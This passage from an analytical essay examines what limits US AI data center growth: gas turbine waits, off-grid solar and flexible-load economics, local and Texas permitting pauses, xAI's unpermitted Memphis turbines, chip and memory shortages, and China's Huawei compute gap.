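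Smaller turbines have been quicker to get. A large combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust heat from a gas turbine to make steam for a second turbine, which saves fuel but takes longer to build. It needs 36 to 48 months from order to operation. A smaller simple-cycle plant has no steam stage and needs 18 to 24 months, according to Epoch AI. These times date from 2025 and may well have grown since, as more buyers have ordered turbines. Simple-cycle turbines based on jet engines can cost over 50% more than combined-cycle equipment, though that comparison rests on a handful of examples.

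xAI went further than anyone. Besides renting turbines, it put some in place before it had permits and bought a gas plant overseas to take apart and ship to the United States. This got xAI its power in months, but there are only so many turbines to rent and foreign plants to dismantle. Newkirk and colleagues expect continued construction to use up the spare capacity that developers now rely on.

"Months, not years" is a fair description for a company that already has turbines or a firm place in line. A company that orders a large turbine from GE Vernova today will probably wait until 2031, however much it offers, unless another customer gives up a slot.

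### Solar power without the grid

Solar panels are not in short supply. By mid-2025, American factories could make 55 GW of panels a year, more than the country installs. The main delays for solar projects come from installation, permits and the wait for a grid connection. A developer could avoid that wait by building the panels next to the data center and running both off the grid.

Newkirk and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, have made the most careful comparison of this idea with the alternatives. They modeled a training site with 100,000 GPUs at 4,317 locations across the continental United States and worked out the cheapest design for each of four power systems:

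- a connection to the grid
- an off-grid gas plant with diesel backup
- off-grid solar and batteries, using alternating current
- off-grid solar and batteries, using direct current

The two solar designs differ in whether they distribute direct or alternating current around the site. Panels, batteries and chips all work on direct current, but most data centers distribute alternating current because that is what the grid supplies. A conventional solar site would therefore convert the electricity to alternating current and back, losing some each time. An all-direct-current site needs less conversion equipment and fewer panels, which saves 9 cents a kilowatt-hour on average, or 18%. In the oil country of West Texas, the modeled cost is 27 cents a kilowatt-hour for direct current and 33 cents for alternating current, a saving of $570 million over the life of the site.

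Each off-grid site had to meet its full demand in 99% of the hours in a year, so for solar the longest run of cloudy days matters more than average sunshine. A site in Colorado and one in northern California get almost the same sunlight over a year, but power costs 21 cents in Colorado and 61 cents in California because the Californian site has a much worse stretch of fog.

On these costs alone the grid usually wins. The authors then add the value of the computing that the developer loses while it waits:

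*speed-adjusted cost = present value of (construction + operation + lost computing) ÷ present value of electricity delivered*

Lost computing is idle GPU-hours multiplied by the $2.40 rental price. "Present value" means that later costs and electricity are discounted at 7% a year. Including lost computing changes the ranking completely.

| Power system | Time to power | Where it is cheapest | Where it is cheapest if gas takes 3 years |
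|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, direct current | 2 years | 85% of locations | about 55% |
| Solar, alternating current | 2 years | None | None |
| Off-grid gas | 4 years | Almost none | 35% |
| Grid | 2.5 to 5 years, by state | 15% | 9% |

By a rough estimate, a year of delay for 100,000 GPUs costs $2.1 billion at $2.40 per GPU-hour. If the site draws 100 megawatts on average, buying solar power at 27 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of grid power at 8 cents costs an extra $170 million a year, or about $2 billion over 25 years, discounted at 7%. Solar is therefore the less expensive choice if it starts at least about a year before the grid connection would have, as it does in much of the country. In East Texas and Georgia, where industrial power costs less than 6 cents and a connection takes about three years, the grid is still less expensive.

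The result for gas depends on turbine deliveries. The model's four years consist of 36 months for the turbine to arrive and about 12 months of work that can't start until it does. But 36 months is the fastest delivery any manufacturer has reported. With the four-to-seven-year waiting lists the same paper describes, a gas plant would take five to eight years and lose almost everywhere. For gas to be ready in three years, the turbine would have to arrive in about two, or the builders would have to do more of the work in advance. The 55% figure therefore applies to a developer that already has a turbine on the way, and the 85% figure to one starting now.

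The most doubtful assumption behind the 85% figure is the two-year schedule for solar. It matches an earlier study of off-grid solar, apparently the same one Epoch AI relies on, so the two sources are not independent. That study gives one to two years for finding land and getting permits and another one to two years for construction, or two to four years in total, so two years is the best case. If solar took three years, it would lose its lead wherever the grid can connect a site in less than about four years.

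Waiting times for grid connections are also uncertain. Newkirk and colleagues had no good data on how long data centers wait, so they used the median time for power plants in each region. The quickest AI campuses have opened sooner than any option in the model would allow, and a developer with a site like that has no reason to build a solar farm.

The 85% is also a share of locations, not projects, and developers don't build data centers evenly across the country. A frontier developer needs a few very good sites, and it may find them in the 15% of places where the grid is the better option. The 85% does show that, in most of the country, a developer stuck in a grid connection queue could do better by leaving it.

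The study covers sites of about 131 megawatts. Solar's cost per kilowatt-hour barely changes with scale, but larger sites need more land. If each gigawatt of data center needs about 5 GW of panels, as Epoch AI's discount implies, a 1 GW campus needs roughly 84 to 150 square kilometers, up to two and a half times the area of Manhattan. The model leaves out any difficulty in buying land. Some of the direct-current safety equipment isn't on the market yet, and nobody has tested a complete system above 100 megawatts.

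As of December 2025, Epoch AI knew of no plans for a gigawatt-scale data center that would run mainly on solar. This is a reason to doubt the two-year schedule at that scale, because developers know better than anyone what delay costs them and have tried some very odd ways of getting power. They may, however, be slow to adopt something new.

### Using less power for a few hours a year

Flexible load is the cheapest way round the grid's limits, because it mostly uses existing power plants and lines that have spare capacity outside peak hours.

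In the best-known estimate, from a Duke University study that Epoch AI cites, the existing American grid could take on 76 GW of new data centers if they cut their annual electricity use by 0.25%. That is three quarters of the capacity of all the country's nuclear plants. With cuts of 1%, the grid could take on 126 GW.

The data centers would make partial cuts spread over about 85 hours a year, reducing their power use by around a quarter on average. A 1 GW campus would run at an average of about 740 megawatts during those hours. The total reduction would equal a full shutdown of 22 hours, which is a quarter of one percent of a year.

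Colangelo, Dawson and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Job Power Elasticity for Power-Flexible AI Training*, measured how much a training job slows down when its chips get less power. They work at Emerald AI, which has a stake in the result because it sells software for flexible data centers. They trained four open models on 8 to 32 Nvidia H200 GPUs, capped each chip's power at various levels between 200 and 700 watts, and recorded the training speed. The main experiment had 131 runs.

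Each job's ratio is the percentage cut in power divided by the percentage loss of speed, averaged over the different power limits. A ratio of 1 means that a job loses speed exactly in proportion to power. Every job did better, with ratios from 1.10 to 2.67, because an H200 responds to a power limit by slowing its calculations while its memory keeps running at nearly full speed. Jobs that spend much of their time waiting for data from memory therefore lose less speed.

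The ratio also varied with the type of model and the stage of training. The median was 1.27 for dense models, which use all their parameters for every piece of text. For mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters at a time, the median was 1.43 in pretraining, the long first stage of training, and 2.10 in fine-tuning on a smaller set of examples. A campus that runs several kinds of job can therefore cut power to fine-tuning jobs more deeply to protect the main pretraining run.

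These ratios are reassuring when applied to the Duke scenario. A 25% cut in power would slow the training of a dense model by about 20%, so over 85 hours a year, the equivalent of 17 hours of training would be lost.

The real loss would probably be larger. Colangelo and colleagues measured only the power of the GPUs, which account for about 40% of a site's total. Cooling needs less power when the chips run cooler, but some of the other equipment draws the same amount regardless. In the worst case, the entire cut would have to come from the GPUs, which would take more than 60% of their power and roughly halve the speed of training. The site would then lose the equivalent of 42 hours of training a year. Even if it shut down completely for all 85 hours, it would lose only 1% of the year. That is about the same disruption as at the off-grid solar sites in Newkirk and colleagues' model, which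 fall short of power in up to 1% of hours.

The experiments were also very small. A frontier run uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips that have to keep in step, so one group of chips with a tighter power limit could slow the rest. Each test lasted only 30 minutes, while a real cut might last hours. S&P Global (2026) reports that a larger demonstration with Nvidia's software cut the power of 256 GPUs by 25% for three hours without interrupting important work. That matches the size of the cut in the Duke scenario, but with far fewer chips than a frontier run uses.

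Batteries could keep the training run from slowing down at all. If a 1 GW campus had to cut its grid draw by a quarter for three hours, a battery of about 750 megawatt-hours could cover the shortfall and recharge overnight.

Batteries matter more when the grid operator demands deeper cuts. In *Battery-Assisted Operation of Hyperscale AI Data Centers under Connect-and-Manage Interconnection Practices*, Lu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) simulated a 250-megawatt training site to which the grid operator could cut supply to zero when lines were full. The simulation combined a standard model of a transmission grid with Australian weather, prices and demand from January 2026.

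The site could shut down without losing work only once an hour, when the training software saved a checkpoint, a copy of the run's progress. On a day when power lines were congested, the site without a battery stood idle for 7.75 hours. With a 400-megawatt-hour battery, it stopped for one hour in total and ran at about 83% of full speed during the other shortages.

The battery also made the site more dependable. With it, the operator could promise 38% more work for that day in advance. Over the whole month, the site missed its daily target on 5 of 31 days with a battery, compared with 17 without one. When Lu and colleagues gave the transmission lines 40% more capacity, the size of the battery hardly mattered. So a developer should look at the local lines before deciding how much storage to buy.

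Some companies have started to use flexible load, which means cutting their power use when the grid is under stress. Google has agreed to do this in Indiana and Tennessee. S&P Global estimates that the wait for a grid connection exceeds six years in the busiest markets, so other developers have a strong reason to do the same.

The terms are the main obstacle to flexible power use by data centers. PJM had proposed to exempt data centers from certain charges if they agreed to lose power first in an emergency, and to make this compulsory if too few volunteered. Data centers objected that existing customers faced no such duty, and utilities said PJM had no authority to create the service. S&P Global expects contracts and regulation to remain a bottleneck even where the technology works, and thinks flexibility could take a few years to become a standard requirement for large new sites.

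Epoch AI also raises the problem of scale against its own argument. Countries have built 100 GW of power plants before, but nobody has tried flexible load at anything close to that size. The 256 GPUs in the demonstration probably drew about a quarter of a megawatt, and 76 GW is about 300,000 times as much. If 76 GW of data centers had to cut their power by a quarter on the same hot afternoon, grid operators would be counting on 19 GW of reductions from companies that lose computing time whenever they comply, and a few large failures could cause blackouts.

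The national estimate also assumes that the lines to each campus have room for the extra power. The gains shrink as more data centers join, because the grid is then close to its limit for more hours of the year. In the Duke figures, cutting four times as much power use yields only 66% more capacity.

These doubts weaken the case for the 100 GW total more than the case for the next campus. A single flexible 1 GW site uses a little over 1% of the 76 GW, and a utility can test whether the site will cut its power use as promised by asking it to and metering the result. Utilities will probably want a few summers of good results before they rely on dozens of such sites, and only four summers remain before the end of 2030.

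## The view that permission to build is the scarcer thing

All of these ways around the grid need someone's consent. Gas turbines need an air permit, and an off-grid solar farm needs a lot of land where the local government will allow panels. A developer with chips, money and a good power plan may still be unable to start without these approvals.

In 2026 permission to build became harder to get, even in places that had welcomed data centers. In August, Texas stopped approving grid connections for the largest ones, and in November Loudoun County, at the center of Northern Virginia's data center market, voted for a 12-month pause. Money helps less with getting permission than with getting turbines. If a county board refuses to rezone the land, the developer can improve its offer, sue or go elsewhere.

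### The permissions a gigawatt campus needs

| Permission | Who usually grants it | How it can stop a site |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | County or city board | The board refuses to rezone the land or to approve the project |
| Air | State or local agency, under the federal Clean Air Act | The agency withholds the permit for turbines and backup generators |
| Water | Local utility for supply, state agency for runoff, Army Corps of Engineers for wetlands | The utility won't supply enough, or an agency holds up earthworks |
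| Transmission route | State utility commission, often with county approval for substations | The commission rejects the line or sends it another way |
| Federal environmental review | Any federal agency that owns the land, funds the project or must permit it | The review delays the agency's decision, or a court orders more study |

Zoning approval usually comes first. If a project is allowed "by right", county staff must approve any plan that meets the written rules. Loudoun ended by-right approval for data centers on March 18, 2025, and a developer there now needs a special exception, with public hearings before the planning commission and the elected board (Schneider and Stolley, 2025). Opponents can now stop a project by persuading a majority of the board, without having to show that the plan breaks a rule.

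Federal environmental review matters less than many people think. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) requires federal agencies to study the effects of their own decisions, so a privately funded campus on private land may need no review, or only a narrow one if it affects a wetland.

Suppose a campus has a 90% chance of getting each of the five permissions, and the decisions are independent. Its chance of getting all five is 59%. But a developer that applies in three such places has a 93% chance of getting at least one site, so a single refusal does it little harm. This strategy fails if many places refuse at once, either because a whole state halts approvals or because opposition spreads from county to county. The effect on national capacity therefore depends on how closely the refusals are linked, and Texas is the best test of that so far.

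### The Texas pause

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott wanted Texas to be an "epicenter of AI development". By June 2026 he was ordering regulators to make data centers pay in full for the electrical equipment that serves them (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). On August 3 he told the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), to stop approving data center connections until they had audited the projects.

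Abbott was up for reelection. Webb (2026), in *Texas data center approval halt scrambles grid plans*, noted that a poll the week before had put him one point ahead of his Democratic challenger, Gina Hinojosa, in a state that hadn't elected a Democratic governor in more than 35 years. Other Republican leaders were also turning against the buildout. Days earlier, the lieutenant governor and a senior state senator had urged the commission to reject $33 billion of new high-voltage lines.

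ERCOT (2026) explained in a presentation on August 20 that the halt applied only to data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more. It had stopped giving them permission to switch on. Seventeen of them had finished every other step, and together they expected to draw 6.6 gigawatts at peak within five years. ERCOT also paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026).

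Factories and other large customers could still connect, as could data centers of 25 to 75 MW. In April, 157 data centers and cryptocurrency mines of that size were waiting to connect, totaling about 8.8 GW. A frontier campus can hardly use the exception for smaller data centers, because 1 GW would have to be split into at least 14 connections.

The August order also didn't cover sites that generated their own power and never requested a grid connection. Abbott largely closed that route on September 21, when he told the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air and stormwater permits, to grant none to data centers until the audits were complete, so developers who had ordered their own turbines now needed his consent too.

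The order worked badly at first. Two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, went through TCEQ's records and found 35 permitting actions for data center projects in the following weeks. The details are in Baddour (2026), in *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*:

- TCEQ fast-tracked 14 permits or assigned engineers to them.
- It approved stormwater coverage for 11 projects.
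- It certified emissions estimates for seven.
- It issued public notice for three.

Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that TCEQ had approved none. The 11 stormwater approvals seem to contradict this. TCEQ later suspended those permits and shut down its automated filing system, so that staff had to review paper applications.

Abbott lost to Hinojosa on November 3. Ten days later his office told TCEQ that the grid operator had finished collecting information on how data centers affect communities, and TCEQ resumed issuing environmental permits, according to The Gilmer Mirror's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026). The halt on those permits had lasted less than eight weeks. Public Citizen objected that the state had not yet shared any findings with the affected communities.

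ERCOT has not published the audit's results as of December 5. It plans to file them on December 10, and the utility commission will discuss them a week later. The grid halt is meant to last until ERCOT has verified which projects qualify for Batch Zero. For the separate review of community impacts, 93% of 465 projects responded.

Early signs suggest that many applicants weren't ready. When ERCOT reviewed 290 of the technical models that developers must submit, it accepted only about 18% at the first attempt. Of 41 requests for exceptions to the entry rules, 21 came from developers who lacked a required study. ERCOT will disqualify projects that fail verification or don't reply, which could shorten the wait for serious developers.

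The audit also links the grid queue to local politics. ERCOT requires some developers to attest that they already hold the approvals their site needs, so a project could lose its place in the study if a county refuses to approve it.

On the assumptions used earlier for the cost of delay, the pause would cost a finished 1 GW campus full of idle chips about $250 million a month, or around $1 billion between August 3 and December 10. Few sites were in that position. Most Batch Zero applicants were waiting for study results due in April 2027, and as of August ERCOT had not moved that date. ERCOT also asked the commission to let 23 large loads stay in the stability studies they needed in order to switch on in the first half of 2027. The pause may cost those projects little or nothing.

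The bigger risk is the "immediate moratorium on data centers" that Hinojosa promised during her campaign, which would last until the legislature passes protections (Bickerton, 2026, *Texas hits brakes on data centers*). She takes office in January, when the legislature also begins a regular session of up to 140 days. The moratorium would delay approvals by several months if it ended with the session, and might last much longer if lawmakers couldn't agree. By CNN's count, about a quarter of America's planned AI construction is in Texas, so developers could not easily move all of it.

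### Loudoun County and other moratoria

Loudoun County has over 250 data centers, according to States Newsroom's *Loudoun County, other Virginia localities consider hitting the brakes on data center* (2026). The article quoted a supervisor who said residents had "basically been begging us" to act. On July 22, 2026, the county board voted 6–1 to have staff study a pause on applications for data centers and the substations that serve them.

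The county's lawyer told the board that Virginia's Supreme Court generally doesn't permit moratoria, and cited a water crisis in Virginia Beach as the kind of emergency that might justify one. He also warned that a pause probably couldn't apply to projects that staff approve without a board vote. *Data Center Moratoria Spread Across the DMV* (2026), by the law firm Venable, explains that Virginia's localities have only the powers that the state gives them, while Maryland's counties have broader authority to govern themselves.

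The Loudoun board voted anyway in September to pause new applications, and in November to delay approvals for data centers and substations for 12 months (Cornfield, 2026, *Virginia’s Loudoun County Pauses Data Centers Building for 12 Months*). It was more careful with projects already under way. When it ended by-right approval in 2025, it exempted 23 unbuilt data centers. Two supervisors later wanted to bring these under the new rules, but the board put off the vote to avoid lawsuits, according to FOX 5 DC's *Vote delayed on proposal to halt Loudoun County data center projects*.

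Key (2026) reported on December 4, in *Two companies sue Loudoun County over denied data center and substation applications*, that two companies had sued the county and its board. These suits challenge individual denials. The pause itself looks easier to challenge, given what the county's lawyer said, but a developer who won that case would gain only the right to have its application considered, and the board could still deny it after a hearing.

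Some companies withdraw rather than fight local opposition. In October, Amazon dropped its plan for data centers on a former university campus in Ashburn after residents and elected officials opposed it (Alnwick, 2026, *Amazon drops plans for data centers on former George Washington University campus*).

Other local governments adopted pauses in the same year.

| Place | Date in 2026 | Measure |
|---|---|---|
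| Montgomery County, Maryland | June | Six-month pause on new permit applications, with a bill to extend it to 18 months |
| Dane County, Wisconsin | June 4 | 18-month halt on zoning permits for hyperscale data centers in unincorporated areas |
| Front Royal and Warren County, Virginia | June | Moratorium |
| Prince George's County, Maryland | July | Two-year moratorium |
| Loudoun County, Virginia | November | 12-month pause on approvals |

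Most of these give officials time to write rules. Dane County, for example, will use its 18 months to study the effects of data centers and draft zoning regulations, according to WisPolitics (2026). A developer who can wait may get clearer rules, though they could also be stricter.

A board can also refuse a project without a moratorium. In July, Prince William County, next to Loudoun, unanimously rejected a change to its land-use plan that would have opened the way for a campus of nearly 2,000 acres (about 8 square kilometers), according to WTOP News' *Prince William Co. supervisors deny 2,000-acre Dulles South data center plans* (2026). The off-grid solar farm for a 1 GW campus would need at least ten times as much land, so it would probably have to go somewhere much emptier.

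Frontier training doesn't need to be near users, so a permit refusal in Northern Virginia matters less for it than one in Texas. The county pauses would seriously limit training only if they spread to the rural areas where developers have gone for space and power.

### How many projects opponents have stopped

Heatmap Pro, the data service of the climate news outlet Heatmap, reviewed press reports, public records and company announcements and found at least 25 American data center projects that developers canceled in 2025 after local opposition, about four times as many as in 2024. Together, the canceled projects would have drawn at least 4.7 gigawatts. They averaged roughly 190 megawatts each, much less than a frontier campus would draw.

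Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security firm 10a Labs, publishes a better-known count with far bigger numbers. It adds up the announced investment in projects that opponents have blocked or delayed. The total was $64 billion for May 2024 to March 2025, and $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025 alone.

This method exaggerates the loss of capacity because it counts the full price of a project even when a dispute delays it by only a few months. Only $18 billion of the first total was for blocked projects, which would buy 0.6 GW of AI campus at $30 billion per gigawatt. Neither count shows how many developers built in another county instead. But both counts end before the pauses of 2026, so they probably understate the opposition developers face now.

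### xAI's turbines in Memphis

xAI is the clearest case of a company that built first and sorted out the permits later. Its first Memphis data center started up in the summer of 2024 with gas turbines beside it and no air permit for them. In the spring of 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents opponents of the site, counted 35 turbines in aerial photographs.

The local regulator, the Shelby County Health Department, said turbines could run without a permit if they stayed in one place for less than 364 days. Opponents replied that the Clean Air Act has no such exception for a power plant of this size, even if its parts are portable. In June 2025 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, gave notice that it would sue. On July 2 the department granted a permit for 15 turbines, valid until January 2027.

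xAI then did something similar just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to power its second Memphis data center. State regulators there also treated the turbines as temporary. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) made clear in a new rule on turbines that portable units are not automatically exempt from air permits. Mississippi approved a permit for 41 turbines in March, and in April the NAACP sued over those that xAI had already been running without one.

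The Memphis turbines ran for about a year before the county granted the permit, so air law didn't stop xAI from getting its power quickly. Fines might not have stopped it either. The Clean Air Act allows penalties of up to about $124,000 a day for each violation. If a court counted each of 35 turbines as a separate violation for a full year, the maximum would be $1.6 billion, and courts rarely impose the maximum. A year's delay for 100,000 GPUs costs about $2.1 billion at rental prices, so a company that cared only about money might choose to pay the fine.

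An order to shut down the turbines would be a much stronger deterrent because it would leave the chips idle. Later developers also can't count on regulators being as accommodating as Shelby County's, now that the EPA has addressed the exemption. I think the case shows that a determined company could proceed before the permit process finished in 2024 and 2025, but it is weak evidence that others can do the same at gigawatt scale.

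### Why people object

Electricity bills are the most common complaint, and the evidence on whether data centers raise them is mixed. A new data center can lower everyone else's bills by sharing the grid's fixed costs. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that, over the previous five years, states where demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases.

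That works while the grid has spare capacity. When capacity runs short, new demand raises the price everyone pays. PJM's independent market monitor calculated that data centers, including ones only forecast, added $9.3 billion to the cost of securing power plant capacity for the year starting in June 2025. PJM serves about 67 million people, so that is nearly $140 per person, although businesses pay part of it directly.

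In a 2024 study, Virginia's legislative research body, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), found that data centers were paying their share of costs at the time. But it projected that growth in demand could add $14 to $37 a month to a typical household's bill by 2040, before inflation, so residents who fear higher bills in the future may be right.

The strain on water supplies depends heavily on the site. JLARC found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Water is a greater concern for a campus that cools by evaporation in a drought-prone part of Texas. Hinojosa told voters that data centers were "guzzling up all our water".

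Noise gets less attention in national debates, but it matters a great deal to people who live beside the cooling fans. Prince William County's *Prince William Board of County Supervisors Votes to Initiate Amendments* describes how the board removed an exemption that had let commercial cooling equipment exceed the night-time noise limit. Quieter fans or more distance from houses can fix most of the noise problem, at a trivial cost for a company spending $30 billion.

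Air quality has become a bigger concern as developers turn to on-site gas. Turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog, and a plant that runs all year pollutes far more than diesel generators that run only during tests and blackouts. On-site gas is the fastest way to get power without relying on the grid, but its pollution also makes it one of the options most likely to anger nearby residents.

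Many people also resent how little say they have. Hinojosa wants to stop data center companies from using non-disclosure agreements, and Texans of both parties have fought projects in their communities. Some opponents want to slow AI itself. Developers could fix or pay for most of the things people complain about, which suggests that better offers would win over some communities. Those offers would be less likely to persuade residents who don't want a huge industrial site nearby on any terms.

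### Why Washington hasn't taken over

Developers and think tanks have mostly asked the federal government for help. In *Build AI in America*, published in July 2025, Anthropic estimated that the American AI industry would need at least 50 GW by 2028. It proposed leasing federal land to data center developers, speeding up environmental reviews by reusing earlier studies, and using federal powers to get transmission lines and grid connections built sooner. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had already suggested "special compute zones" where the government would coordinate permits for very large clusters.

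The administration adopted much of this. On July 23, 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to shorten or waive NEPA reviews for large data centers and to offer federal land. The next day, the Energy Department named four sites in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

These measures help with federal permissions, which are the smallest obstacle for a typical campus. FERC's orders on grid connections don't affect zoning. The EPA can relax national air rules, but state and local agencies issue most air permits and can usually set stricter terms.

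Developers can get around a hostile county board by building on federal land, where local zoning has little force. But leasing that land is a federal decision that can require environmental review. The site also needs air permits, water and, in most cases, a power line across land the government doesn't own. States decide where most such lines go, and FERC can overrule them only in corridors the Energy Department has designated.

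Congress could go further and override local zoning for data centers. That would deny voters in both parties a say over a very unpopular kind of building, and even an administration keen to build has avoided it. When Trump signed an order in December 2025 that sought to override state AI laws, he told his advisers not to propose legislation overriding state rules on data center infrastructure, apart from general permitting reforms.

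## The view that chips, memory and money still set the limit

A developer with power and permits still needs chips, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), which makes nearly all of the best ones, can't keep up with its orders. TSMC's head, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that he had asked the cloud companies about their electricity supply. He said they told him they had started planning it five or six years earlier, and that "silicon from TSMC is a bottleneck", according to Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*.

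The cloud companies had a reason to say this, because TSMC was deciding how many factories to build and might have built fewer if they had admitted to a shortage of power. TSMC's later evidence is better. By October it was making its own estimate of demand, which allowed for its customers' finances, construction and power supply, and it had sent a team to the United States to check on power and data centers. 박 (2026) reported in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"* that demand still exceeded supply. TSMC was also trying to calm investors that day, because chip stocks were falling. But it would lose a lot of money if it built factories for chips that nobody could power, so it has good reason to get the estimate right.

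### Which part runs out first

TSMC prints a chip's circuits, called logic, on thin disks of silicon called wafers. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds data to the logic quickly. TSMC then mounts the logic and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, a step called advanced packaging. The factories need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines to print the smallest features, and only the Dutch company ASML makes those.

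A finished chip needs all of these, so the scarcest one limits how many chips can be made. From late 2024 to early 2025 it was packaging, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC expanded its packaging lines, and memory became the scarcest, partly because each new chip uses more of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice as much as the H200. The four largest American chip designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion in 2024, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to last through 2027.

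The research firm SemiAnalysis ranks wafers as the tightest limit and memory as the second. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) argues that capacity on TSMC's 3-nanometer process is the scarcest input because all the main families of AI chips are moving to it in the same year. In 2024 and 2025, four AI chip designers used only about 11% of the world's most advanced wafers and could get more by outbidding phone and laptop makers. Chiam and colleagues expect AI to take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometer output in 2026 and 86% in 2027.

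Outbidding other customers can't continue for much longer at those levels. Raising AI's share of wafers from 60% to 86% gives it about 1.4 times as many without any new factory. After that, only 14% is left, and growth has to come from new factories or better chips.

Shifting even a large share of phone chip production to AI would add only modestly to AI capacity. If TSMC gave AI a quarter of the 3-nanometer wafers meant for phones in 2026, it could make about 700,000 more of Nvidia's new Rubin GPUs. A gigawatt of facility power runs about 370,000 GPUs in GB200 racks, so at that rate the extra GPUs would need about 1.9 GW, or 4% of the rough estimate of 44 GW for all the world's AI sites. Newer racks may draw more power, which would raise the figure somewhat.

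Those GPUs would also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory. Making more HBM therefore leaves less memory for phones, laptops and servers. *Memory Mania* (Patel, Wang and Xie, 2026) reported in February that memory prices were doubling again. Ordinary memory has become so expensive that its makers can earn at least as much from it as from HBM, so AI companies will probably have to pay more in their next contracts to get extra HBM.

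*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on an interview with SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel, gives a longer timeline. He places the bottleneck in packaging in 2023, in power and data centers in 2024 and 2025, in wafers and memory from 2026, and in EUV machines from 2028 to 2030. This fits the executives' remarks about power, which date from 2024 and 2025.

Chip production is still growing despite the shortage. Broadcom, which helps Google make its TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, 65% more than in the previous quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The combined computing power of these shipments doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. If these TPUs are as efficient as Nvidia's GB200, one quarter's output of this one chip family needs about 1.6 GW of IT power. Chips are short because demand is growing even faster than production,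 and a small slowdown in demand could turn the chip shortage into a power shortage.

### What China shows

China has expanded its power supply enormously, but so far electricity hasn't been enough to close its gap with the United States in AI. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, including the chips China makes itself. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, argue that the power expansion could help China narrow the gap.

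Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has one of the country's biggest AI sites at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its computing capacity in four steps:

1. They identified the cooling units on each building in satellite images and worked out from the heat they could remove how much IT power the building had. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI, with 286 megawatts between them.
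2. They looked for signs that each building was running, such as moving fans and water vapor. Three were, with 170 megawatts.
3. They used Huawei's chip sales, with a four-month delay for installation, to estimate which chips would be in the racks. The result was about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B.
4. They counted each 910C as 0.76 of an H100, which gave a total of about 81,000 H100-equivalents.

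Colossus 2 in Memphis, the world's largest AI data center, has about 14 times as much as Horinger. The estimate for Horinger is uncertain, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000, or 3% to 12% of Colossus 2.

Horinger's less efficient chips account for a factor of 2.6 in this gap, and its lower power use accounts for the remaining factor of about five. Horinger gets about 480 H100-equivalents from each megawatt of IT power, while a site full of Nvidia GB200 racks gets about 1,250. With GB200s and the same electricity, Horinger would have about 210,000 H100-equivalents, or 19% of Colossus 2's capacity.

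The satellite images can't show why Huawei hasn't built a larger site. Cottier and Bye assumed that Huawei had filled the racks to the area's usual level, which Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts at about 76%. Their method therefore wouldn't detect a hall that was short of chips.

The evidence that chips are the cause comes from Huawei. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*, reported that the company put off selling its AI chips abroad because it couldn't meet demand at home. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about a twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia. Memory is a large part of the problem, since American export controls cut Huawei off from the main suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM)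 as its domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

Chinese companies also work hard to get foreign chips. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) gives a middle estimate of about 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. Chinese firms also rent about a million H100-equivalents in foreign data centers, which could reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026). The capacity they already rent is over ten times Horinger's, so the site is a poor measure of what Chinese developers can use. But companies with plenty of power at home would have little reason to rent so much abroad if they could get enough chips at home.

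China can also build bigger sites when it has chips for them. Epoch AI estimates in *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) that a site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, has overtaken Horinger with 108,000 H100-equivalents and should reach 341,000 by the third quarter of 2027.

China's case therefore shows that abundant electricity doesn't produce much AI capacity without good chips. It is much less informative about the United States, because China's chip shortage partly results from American policy. American developers can buy the chips that Huawei can't match, and a country that gets 72% of the world's AI computing power is much more likely to run short of sites with enough power to run it.

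A commenter on *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, a post on the forum LessWrong, thinks China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States after 2030, when China may have its own EUV machines and American developers may be facing worse power shortages. That depends on China learning to build EUV machines, which only one company in the world now sells.

### Whether investors will keep paying

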